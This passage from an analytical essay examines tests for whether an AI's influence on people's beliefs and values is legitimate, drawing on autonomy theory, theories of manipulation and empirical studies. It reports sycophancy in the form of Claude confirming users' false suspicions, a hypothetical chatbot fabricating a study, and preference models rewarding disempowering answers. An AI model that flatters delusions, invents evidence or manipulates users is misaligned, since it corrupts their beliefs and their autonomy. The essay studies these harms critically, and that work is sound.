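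Ann and Beth came to the same values by different routes, so a test of where people end up can't distinguish them. But Mele's condition is hard to apply to chatbots, because a conversation rarely bypasses a person's capacities altogether. The voter who read the invented study thought about it and drew a reasonable conclusion.

John Christman's test handles her case better. In a 1991 article, he proposed that a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have if she had paid attention. He also required that nothing inhibit her reflection at the time, and that she be minimally rational and not deceive herself. If the voter had known the chatbot was making up its study, she would have resisted. The surveyor watched every step of his change of mind and didn't resist. So Christman's test, applied to beliefs instead of desires, gives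 the answers most people would give.

"Wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention" is a counterfactual, so the route-based account hasn't escaped them. But this one is about something else. To apply the convergence standard, we need to know what the voter would have thought of the minimum wage in a world where the chatbot was silent. To apply Christman's test, we need to know what she would have thought of the chatbot's methods in this one. That is usually easier to find out, since someone can often tell her what happened and see how she takes it. (Whether her approval after the fact should settle the matter is another question.)

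This view also shares some of the reflection baseline's problems. The voter's reaction may depend on whether she hears that the chatbot "presented the issue through personal stories" or that it "worked on her feelings", and both descriptions may be accurate. The wording of the condition also matters. Niker and colleagues describe a family of theories, including Christman's and Dworkin's, on which a person's values must "have (or could have) survived the right kind of critical reflection". "Would have" is much stricter than "could have", because almost any value could survive reflection under favorable conditions.

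Niker and colleagues think that acquiring a value authentically isn't enough for autonomy either. They borrow the case of Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. He acquired this view authentically half a century ago, and it fits with everything else he values. His son's children are flourishing even though their parents aren't married, but Pat can't reconsider his view. Niker and colleagues argue that this inability makes him less autonomous, because autonomy also requires *evidence-responsiveness*, the ability to revise one's values when experience gives reason to doubt them.

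On this view, the route continues after someone forms a belief. If the voter learns that the study was invented, and her sister then gets the figures out after all, she can stay at 7 for a good reason. The chatbot still wronged her on Tuesday, but her view no longer has anything wrong with it.

### What manipulation does to the route

Unlike theories of autonomy, which start from the person who changes, theories of manipulation start from whoever changes her. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews these theories using an example in which Irving, having failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants, turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt and nagging.

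One group of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means bypassing it completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of Irving's tactics count, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence that works without giving reasons, too much counts as manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing up for a job interview. A chatbot with a friendly manner would also be manipulating everyone who talks to it. A narrower version treats manipulation as hidden influence, which covers the invented study but not nagging, because people notice when someone nags them.

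Other theorists treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or a fixation on something irrelevant. This account covers the chatbot that kept bringing up the voter's cleaner, even if everything it said about the cleaner was true. It still doesn't cover nagging or sulking, which work by pressure.

Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account", from a 2025 book that the encyclopedia discusses, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. The definition is meant to cover both deception and pressure. Noggle counts adopting a false belief as a mistake, and he counts giving in to pressure as one too, because the person acts against her own better judgment. It isn't clear that pressure always works this way. A father who buys his teenager a phone after a month of nagging may have sensibly decided that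 ending the nagging was worth the money.

The most useful theories for judging how someone reached a belief describe manipulation as a failure to track reasons. Moti Gorin argues that manipulators deliberately use influence that fails to track them. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The voter is an example of the second. She had good reason to move to 7, and the figures in her sister's bag would have shown her that reason, but she moved because of a study that doesn't exist. Renzo writes about reasons for action, but the same idea applies to belief.

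These accounts still need to specify which reasons count. If only actual reasons count, a chatbot that repeats a mistaken official figure has led the voter away from them through no fault of its own. If anything the voter sees as a reason counts, a chatbot could track her reasons perfectly by appealing to her prejudices.

A route-based account also gives a reason to object to the restaurant chain whose chatbot told every user about the struggling employers first. The chain could reply that a chatbot has to begin somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this kind of excuse well with the example of Jones, who is bound to bump into people on a crowded subway car but isn't thereby entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, any order a chatbot uses will have some effect, but the chain chose this one for its effect.

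Influencing someone by a bad route isn't always wrong on balance. For example, Irving might use a guilt trip to stop Tonya from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. Many people would forgive him, but they would probably also think he should have tried something else first. This suggests that there was something wrong with the guilt trip, even though its good results outweighed the wrong.

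### When nobody intends the change

Irving knows what he wants from Tonya, but a chatbot or recommender may have no intentions at all. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It may end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody chose them.

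Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, has an account that fits such systems. *Rethinking Manipulation* sets out this "indifference view", which holds that no manipulator chooses methods in order to reveal reasons to the person being influenced. An engineer can check for that by looking at what the designers rewarded. If they rewarded only movement on the 0–10 scale, the system is indifferent to reasons. But an indifferent chatbot may still use a sound argument because sound arguments happen to work. If the voter follows the argument and finds it convincing, she can complain about the company's attitude to her, but hardly about how she came to her view.

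In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, AI-safety researcher Nora Ammann treats a change in someone's values as illegitimate if the person lacks the ability to determine the process for themselves and correct its course, or if something seriously impedes that ability. Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts, and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks as a recommender shows Finley one video about it after another.

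All three now love jazz, and Ammann would object to what happened to Elsa but not to jazz itself. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's financial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can become compulsive. The result of a convergence test would depend on whether Finley would have discovered jazz anyway, perhaps through a friend, but that seems to have little to do with what is worrying about the case.

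Ammann accepts that this standard will sometimes rule out good results. A button that made everyone in the world peaceful would fail it unless the process let people back out. One reader suggested also accepting changes that a person's idealised self would endorse. Ammann was wary of this because a person may have several idealised selves, and nobody knows what they would accept.

The same standard can count against an AI that keeps people as they are. Ammann worries about assistants that suggest hobbies or friends based on what a user already values, making the user less likely to come to value anything new. Under the no-AI baseline, such an assistant is at fault only if the user would have changed without it.

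### Beliefs that people hand over

Ammann is concerned with values. For beliefs, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, have proposed a related idea. People already save themselves mental effort by keeping passwords on a computer. In *belief offloading*, they leave it to an AI to form, maintain or revise a belief. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions:

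- *Dependence*: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI framed, synthesised or recommended it.
- *Commitment*: she goes on to endorse the belief, reason from it or act on it.
- *Sustained conformity*: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the AI originally told her.

One of their examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive British supermarket, and the newcomer starts shopping there regularly. In time other people see the newcomer as posh, and so does the newcomer. After a little thought about money and friends, the newcomer would have picked Aldi, which is cheaper.

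Guingrich and colleagues first state that an interaction counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets all three conditions. Later they allow that it may already qualify under the first two, and that the third marks the point where the belief becomes stable. The voter who forgot the invented study by spring offloaded her belief under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

The dependence condition brings back the unaided view. To distinguish offloading from ordinary testimony, Guingrich and colleagues specify that the AI presents the claim in a way the person "would not have independently produced". This is also true of the surveyor. He believes that nobody can trisect every angle because of how the chatbot set out the proof, he acted on this belief by giving up his search, and he will probably hold it for the rest of his life. Read literally, the conditions class his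 belief as offloaded, even though he checked every line of the proof.

Their distinction between delegation and offloading is more helpful here. Someone who delegates leaves the research to the AI but decides for herself what to believe, while someone who offloads believes a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it. The surveyor delegated, and the newcomer to Cambridge offloaded. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what each person's belief is based on, not what they would have believed without the chatbot.

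### Values that shift at work

Buijsman and colleagues think that a person's values can become less her own even if nobody manipulates her. In *Autonomy by Design*, they argue that using AI to help make decisions in a particular field, such as medicine or finance, can bias how people form the values they work by. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious than some other losses of autonomy. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an assistant.

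*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarises two objections from a 2025 commentary by Aboodi. The first is that such shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but aren't a separate problem. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman and colleagues maintain that it is bad in itself for people to become alienated from their own identity through changes they don't perceive. They add that language models tend to match American values, which makes the problem especially serious for people from other cultures.

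A hospice doctor might use software that ranks treatments by expected survival. After three years, she gives more weight to the length of her patients' lives and less to their comfort, without having noticed the change. Nobody tricked or pressured her. If she would be dismayed to learn how this happened, then by Christman's test the new priority isn't fully hers, and Buijsman and colleagues are right that something can go wrong without a manipulator. If she wouldn't mind, Aboodi's objection looks stronger, because people often pick up values from workplaces, cities and spouses without noticing. The two sides may also mean different things by "manipulation". On Klenk's view, a company that never asked whether its rankings gave doctors good reasons might count as manipulating them.

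The cultural objection seems weaker. A grandmother who believes families should make medical decisions together can object to software that has taught her children to decide alone. She is defending a way of life and doesn't need to care about individual autonomy to do so.

### Whether people weigh the reasons they get

Anyone with a transcript can check whether a chatbot gave good reasons, but it's harder to know whether those reasons changed the person's mind. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in three online studies in the United Kingdom. They gave participants everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what the person should do, from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

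In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by a language model. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

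The second study, with 490 people, tested whether a chatbot's bad track record would weaken its influence. Participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing its advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to be useless on the other problems. It advised one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version's advice at −33 on average and the good version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then saw the same sensible-looking advice on the dilemma, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in how far it shifted their answers.

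In the third study, 663 people used the good version, which always recommended the selfish option. One group got the recommendation with good reasons. Another got it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons. The last group got it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

| What came with the recommendation | Average change in answers |
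|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

(Landes and colleagues report the change for good reasons only as part of a combined average, from which it works out at about 10.)

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation itself, as long as nothing about the advice looks obviously wrong. They also report that another team, using a single life-and-death dilemma, found that adding a justification did not change how persuasive ChatGPT's advice was.

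That is good evidence that people defer to AI moral advice, but weaker evidence that the reasons given have no effect. A gap of three points could be real and still too small for this study to detect. And anyone who hears about the laptop already knows the main reason for breaking the promise, which is a hundred dollars. The good reasons may have added little because participants had already thought of them. It would be useful to repeat the study with dilemmas where the advice contains an important fact participants don't know.

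Participants also rated how far they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice. These ratings were nearly the same in all three groups (p = 0.94), although absurd reasons moved people in the opposite direction from the other advice. On the whole, participants reported that the AI hadn't affected their answers, but the average answer moved in all three groups.

On this view, honest conduct by the AI isn't enough. Two voters can get the same accurate account of wages and jobs in identical chatbot transcripts and come to the same view, one because she followed the argument and the other because the chatbot seemed to be in favour.

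### Trust in experts

Deferring to experts can be a good route to a belief, and it is how nearly everyone with a legitimate belief about the age of the Earth came to hold it. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who teaches people that there are more than four phases of matter. Her students believe it because she seems to know what she is talking about, which is reasonable as long as they have no good reason to doubt her. A route-based account has to allow this. But any plausible explanation of why it is reasonable has to include the fact that physicists tend to be right about physics, which is a fact about where the route usually ends. So the quality of a route depends partly on whether it tends to lead to the truth, though not on whether it leads to the view the person would have reached unaided.

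Trust in an expert should also fall when the expert performs badly. In the second study, people reported less trust after bad performance, but the next piece of advice moved them no less. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people often get no warning when an AI is failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient didn't hold their breath during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate, but a chatbot's wrong answer may look just like its right ones.

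Deference is harder to defend on moral questions. Many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so, partly because the believer gains no understanding of why it would be wrong. The voter's question has both factual and moral parts. She can reasonably take a reliable chatbot's word for how many people in her state earn less than $20 an hour. But if she also takes its word for how to weigh a café owner's livelihood against a carer's rent, she has let it make the decision for her.

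### Upbringing

Three-year-olds don't become kind by being reasoned with. Cohen describes a parent who gets a small daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that she is truly a grown-up if she can dress faster than the parent. Cohen counts this as manipulation, and parents do it every day. People acquire many of their deepest values through years of such tricks, along with praise, imitation and stories. If a bad route makes a value illegitimate, it is hard to see how anyone's values could be legitimate.

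Mele's theory can accept much of this, because a small child has few capacities to bypass, but for the same reason it seems to accept a cult that starts early enough. A woman who learns that she cares about low-paid workers because her mother organised a union will probably pass Christman's test, since few people would mind learning that. A woman who grew up in a cult may not mind learning where her views came from either, because the cult also taught her what to object to. Christman can exclude her by insisting that the cult inhibits her reflection, but he then needs some way to show that the cult did this and the union organiser didn't.

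The most promising difference between the two women is whether each can now change her mind in response to evidence. The organiser's daughter can read a study showing that a higher minimum wage cost jobs in some town, and change her mind about the policy. If the cult's indoctrination worked, the woman raised in it can't do anything similar. Niker and colleagues found this ability missing in Pat, and it is close to the ability to change course that Ammann asks for. Using it as the standard would allow parents their tricks with pyjamas, and would also give a way to judge an AI tutor that a child uses from the age of five. At fifteen, she should be able to hear a good argument against something the tutor taught her and be moved by it. Unfortunately, this test takes ten years, and by then the company will have replaced the tutor many times.

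## Tests based on the person's approval, on openness and on accuracy

A company can test an AI's influence by asking people whether they are glad of it and whether they would still accept it if they knew how it worked, and by checking whether they have come to believe more true things. None of these tests requires working out what a person would have thought without the AI. The company can also run them now, which matters because it can't wait ten years to learn whether its AI tutor left a child able to change her mind.

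### Approval before and after

The best-known approval test comes from research on *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options or changing prices much. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted governments and employers to steer people only in ways that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". A canteen may put fruit at eye level if its customers would rather eat more fruit, whatever the manager prefers. By the same standard, the chatbot serves the voter well if it tells her how many people in her state earn less than $20 an hour and she is glad to know, even if she would never have found the figure herself.

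But people's judgments change, and it is unclear from the phrase which one counts. Bob would refuse the conspiracy theories beforehand but loves them once converted. Diana resents her trainer's nudges while she is on the couch but is grateful after the workout. Derek is eager to become a poet but then hates it. If an AI needs approval only afterwards, it can nudge Diana but also convert Bob. If it needs approval only beforehand, it can't convert Bob, but it also can't nudge Diana, and it can still push Derek into poetry.

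Byrnes chose to test influence by whether the person approves of it beforehand. In a footnote to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he pointed out that successful brainwashing leaves its victim glad of it afterwards. Influence can make a person approve of it, so the more thoroughly an AI can change someone, the less we can judge its influence by her approval afterwards.

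Approval beforehand has the opposite problem, because the person can veto the influence before learning anything from it. On Friday, the surveyor would probably have refused to look at a proof that his search was hopeless, but by Monday he had checked every step and might have been glad of it. One answer is to ask people whether they approve of the methods instead of the results. Even on Friday, the surveyor might have agreed that anyone who finds a mistake in his work should show him. The voter can likewise agree to hear the best evidence without agreeing to end at 7. This is the most attractive form of the approval test, though few people think about methods before they open a chatbot.

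An AI might also influence the approval it will need later. Byrnes considered having an AI learn which kinds of interaction people judge to be good, and then stick to those. He doubted that this would restrain the kind of AI he works on, because people's judgments and culture can shift gradually, and an AI with its own aims could help shift them.

### Whether there is a settled preference to consult

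In a 2018 article, Sunstein divided nudges into several kinds. Some help people get what they already clearly want, as a satnav does. Others help people with self-control problems that they acknowledge. In other cases, people have no clear preference beforehand, or acquire one because of the nudge. Sunstein accepted that his standard may not give a single answer in these cases.

The British economist Robert Sugden thinks the difficulty is more general. In a 2016 article with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticised behavioural economists for picturing an "inner rational agent", with settled and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Suppose a customer takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. An economist who says she really prefers fruit assumes that, if she made no mistakes, she would prefer it wherever it was placed.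 But she may not have made a mistake, and perhaps her appetite just depends on what she sees first.

Some of the voter's opinions may be like this. If she would end at 7 after hearing about low-paid workers first but at 1 after hearing about small employers first, she may sincerely approve of either result. Both chatbots then pass the approval test, just as they passed the set version of the reflection baseline.

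*Constructive Alignment* accepts that interaction helps to create preferences, and surrounds approval with other conditions. The paper calls them "meta-preferences", meaning limits on how an AI may change someone while it tries to improve her well-being. One is the cap on how far and how fast the AI may shift what she wants. The others are:

- *Inner coherence*. The AI should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. For example, someone may take on more work to support a family and end up never seeing them.
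- *Reflective endorsement*. At the end of a chosen period, the person should not look back and wish that the AI had done something else that was readily available.
- *Epistemic integrity*. The AI should not add to the factual errors that shape what she wants, and may reduce them where there is reliable evidence.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*. The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

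Reflective endorsement alone would allow Bob's conversion, because the Bob who judges it has already been converted. With all the conditions applied together, the cap would probably rule out so large a change, and epistemic integrity would rule out the false theories. But a slow change in values that involves no factual error could satisfy every condition if the person ends up approving of the result. The paper also doesn't say when the person should judge the change, so an AI company could choose a date before the person starts to regret it.

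### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on people's approval in practice. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations, to protect users' privacy. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

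Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less authentic or her actions less in line with her values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

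A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. It then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. Anthropic's post on the study gives the rates of severe potential.

| What might be distorted | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
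|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it can show a higher rate than the one before it.)

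These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too readily than by inventing things, which was rare. For example, a user would suspect that colleagues or the police were watching her and ask whether she was crazy, and Claude would reply with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". This is a problem for the no-AI baseline because someone who arrives with a false suspicion might have kept it anyway, in which case a chatbot that told her she was right would pass. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion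 grew as the exchange continued, so Claude probably made a difference to many of these people, though nobody knows how many.

Users seemed to like these conversations at the time. In a separate set of conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them later, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, frequently regretted it at once, saying things like "It wasn't me." The Decoder reports that ratings fell below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments.

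Approval after the fact seems to work better for actions than for beliefs. Someone can see that a text message has ended a relationship, but she can't regret a false belief while she still thinks it is true. Part of this contrast comes from the method. Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs that an action or value judgment had been distorted, so low ratings in those cases are unsurprising, whereas they could recognise false beliefs from what people did afterwards. They also saw only single conversations, so a user who regretted her divorce a year later would appear in the data as satisfied. They think their figures are probably too low for reasons like this.

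The ratings matter beyond this study because AI companies use people's immediate preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like so that those predictions can be used as training rewards. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the more disempowering of two answers higher. A company that used immediate approval to judge whether influence was legitimate would therefore reward some disempowering conversations.

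### Whether the influence survives disclosure

Thaler and Sunstein had another rule for governments, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens in public. For an AI, the equivalent is to ask whether its influence would survive being disclosed to the person. This *disclosure test* can mean at least three things:

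- Would the influencer be willing to tell her?
- Would she accept the influence once she knew?
- Would the influence still work?

The invented study fails the test on every reading. But Irving, who nags Tonya until she gives in, hides nothing, and the nagging works even though she knows what he is doing. His nagging fails only if the test requires her to accept the method.

Whether an influence still works after it is disclosed is a poor guide to whether it was fair, because strong defaults and skilled advocates remain effective after disclosure, just as good arguments do. In a 2015 experiment by the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues, participants filled in forms about their end-of-life medical care with some answers already selected. Telling them about the preselection did little to weaken its effect. In Kalla's field experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted people's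 views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert influence did.

Asking whether the person would accept the influence if she knew the method is more useful, and is close to Christman's test. It improves on asking only whether she approves afterwards, because the voter may be pleased with her new view until she hears that the study doesn't exist. The test also doesn't require a definition of manipulation. If a company invents a trick that no philosopher has described, someone can still explain it to users and see whether they object.

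Brainwashing remains a problem for tests based on the person's approval, since a brainwashed person may learn exactly what happened to him and be grateful. One remedy is to describe the process to people who haven't been through it and ask whether they would want it done to them.

Disclosure also requires that somebody knows how the influence worked. A company may be able to say only that its recommender kept whatever notifications people clicked on. That is honest, but it doesn't tell Finley why the notification about jazz worked so well.

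### Whether beliefs become more accurate

The most direct way to judge influence on a factual belief is to check whether the belief got better. *Constructive Alignment* suggests several measures of error, including the *Brier score*, which suits forecasts and other beliefs that people can state as probabilities. If someone gives a claim the probability p, her score is

> (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

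Suppose more than a quarter of workers in the voter's state earn less than $20 an hour. She gives this a probability of 0.2, so her score is 0.64. After the chatbot shows her the official figures, she gives it 0.9, and her score falls to 0.01. The chatbot has improved her belief, whether or not her sister was about to tell her the same thing.

Judging influence by accuracy settles several cases that are difficult for the convergence standard. The surveyor was nearly certain that a method for trisecting angles existed, and now he knows that none does. Bob's conspiracy theories are false, so an AI that talks him out of them with good evidence has helped him, even if unlimited reflection would have made him more convinced of them.

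Asking whether a belief became better supported is usually fairer than asking whether it became truer. A chatbot that quoted the best figures available did nothing wrong if the state later corrects them. This test also works for unresolved questions. Economists disagree about how a $20 minimum wage would affect jobs in rural Mississippi, so a chatbot that lowers the voter's confidence in her answer from 95% to 60% has probably improved her belief, whichever side turns out to be right.

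The epistemic integrity condition is stricter than a total score:

> E[error in b at step t + 1] ≤ error in b at step t, for every belief b that shapes what the person wants

The condition requires that the expected error not rise for any of these beliefs at any step. Suppose an accurate film about one home carer corrects the voter's idea of a carer's budget but leads her to overestimate how many people live that way. The condition forbids the film because the second belief gets worse, even if she is better informed overall. That seems too strict for an honest teacher, who often has to simplify one thing to explain another. The paper advises caution where reliable evidence is limited.

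The condition covers only factual error, so an accuracy test cannot settle moral disagreement. Even with all the figures, the voter still has to weigh a café owner's livelihood against a carer's rent. If the chatbot plays on her guilt about her own cleaner, it may move her from 3 to 7 without changing any of her factual beliefs. The chatbot would then pass an accuracy test, which could not distinguish its influence from that of a friend who moves her the same distance by asking, gently and once, what she thinks she owes the people who work for her.

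A trick can also lead someone to a true belief. Suppose the invented study happens to give the correct share of low-paid workers. The voter's score on that claim still improves from 0.64 to 0.01. The invented study doesn't support the claim, and her belief in the study is a new error. But the chatbot could have had the same effect just by sounding confident, as Landes and colleagues' participants moved towards recommendations that came without reasons. In that case she would have a true belief and no false ones, and we would have to look at how she formed the belief to say what was missing.

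Accuracy is still well worth checking, all the more because chatbots seem to become less accurate as developers make them more persuasive.

### Four conversations about the minimum wage

The tests give different results for the voter depending on how the chatbot moved her. In the last row, the restaurant chain's chatbot tells her who owns it and that it will start with the employers, and she goes from 3 to 1. In the other rows, she goes from 3 to 7. The answers are guesses about a typical voter.

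| What the chatbot did | Would she have agreed beforehand? | Is she glad afterwards? | Would she accept it if she knew the method? | Are her beliefs more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true figures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cited an invented study | No | Yes, until she finds out | No | No |
| Played on guilt about her cleaner | No | Perhaps | Probably not | No change |
| Openly put the employers' case first | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | Yes, about employers |

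Testing whether the person is glad afterwards hardly separates the honest chatbot from the liar, and the accuracy test can't rule out playing on guilt. The tests of agreement beforehand and acceptance after disclosure both give the answers most people would expect in the first three rows of the table.

The chain's chatbot is harder to judge. If it is clearly labelled as the chain's, it resembles a lobby group's leaflet, which people have long known how to read. But if half the state relied on it for news about wages, a banner naming the owner would help less, because many people would never hear about the carers. The voter might accept everything the chatbot told her and still object to what it left out. An accuracy test would detect the omission only if somebody thought to ask her about carers.

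### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents about how their models should influence people, and neither makes the convergence standard its rule.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly judges influence by the means used. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reason. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test: influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has probably gone wrong. For people who come to depend on Claude, the test is approval, meaning whether they would endorse their reliance on reflection. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and respect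 people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning. A voter who moves from 3 to 7 by following an honest argument has still reasoned for herself, so this requirement is met even if she would otherwise have stayed at 3.

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, relies more on the user's own decision. It names five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

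*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that uses something close to the reflection baseline but does not accept it as a justification for acting. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI's reason is that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines her agency. The passage is mainly about carrying out requests, but the same rule would make sense for opinions. A chatbot that predicts the voter would reach 7 on reflection could use that prediction to choose which facts to mention, but not to justify pushing her there.

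OpenAI has also long had rules about the influencer's aims and methods. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports these red lines haven't changed.

The documents describe what the companies want, and Claude was telling some users that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" a month before Anthropic published its current wording. The documents also don't settle what to do when people ask for the influence. Many people in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude whether they were in the wrong and wanted a verdict. OpenAI's new guidance on agency consists of defaults, and users can override many of the Spec's defaults, so a voter could probably tell ChatGPT to skip the evidence and just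 say which way to vote. She would have approved of the influence beforehand and known how it worked, but she would still have no reasons of her own for her vote.

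## Do people who deliberate separately end up in the same place?

The convergence standard assumes that a person would have reached one definite view without the AI. Suppose 200 copies of the voter each spent a weekend discussing the minimum wage with a different dozen strangers. If nearly all of them ended up with a view near 5, a company could compare its chatbot's effect with that figure. If half ended up at 2 and half at 8, the average would still be 5, even though none of them held that view.

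Researchers can measure how far the average opinion of a large sample moves, and they can put similar people into separate groups to see whether the groups reach different views. They can't copy an individual voter to see what view that person would have reached unaided.

### What 523 voters did in Dallas

In September 2019, the organisers of *America in One Room* brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and 523 of them completed it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 people who only filled in the questionnaires. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. The parties began far apart on 26 of these, with at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other.

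| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |

These are large shifts for one weekend, and the control group hardly moved. The parties' averages came closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, sometimes because only one party moved towards the other. Among people who started at 0 or 10, the narrowing was significant on all 26 proposals. Some of them would have looked more moderate the second time anyway, because they could only move inwards, but the comparison with the control group allows for this. On the 21 proposals that had divided the parties less sharply, the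 parties moved significantly closer on only five.

Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59% after deliberation, partly because participants from different regions worried about a national rule that ignored local conditions. If deliberation on $20 had the same effect, a chatbot that raised the voter's support from 3 to 7 would be moving her in the opposite direction. The comparison is loose, since $20 is a different proposal and prices have risen since 2019.

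### Whether another sample would move the same way

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On the economy, the average moved 0.53 points toward the conservative end, with a standard error of about 0.07. If participants had changed their minds independently of one another, this average shift would be quite repeatable, and a second sample of the same size would probably have moved between 0.34 and 0.72 points.

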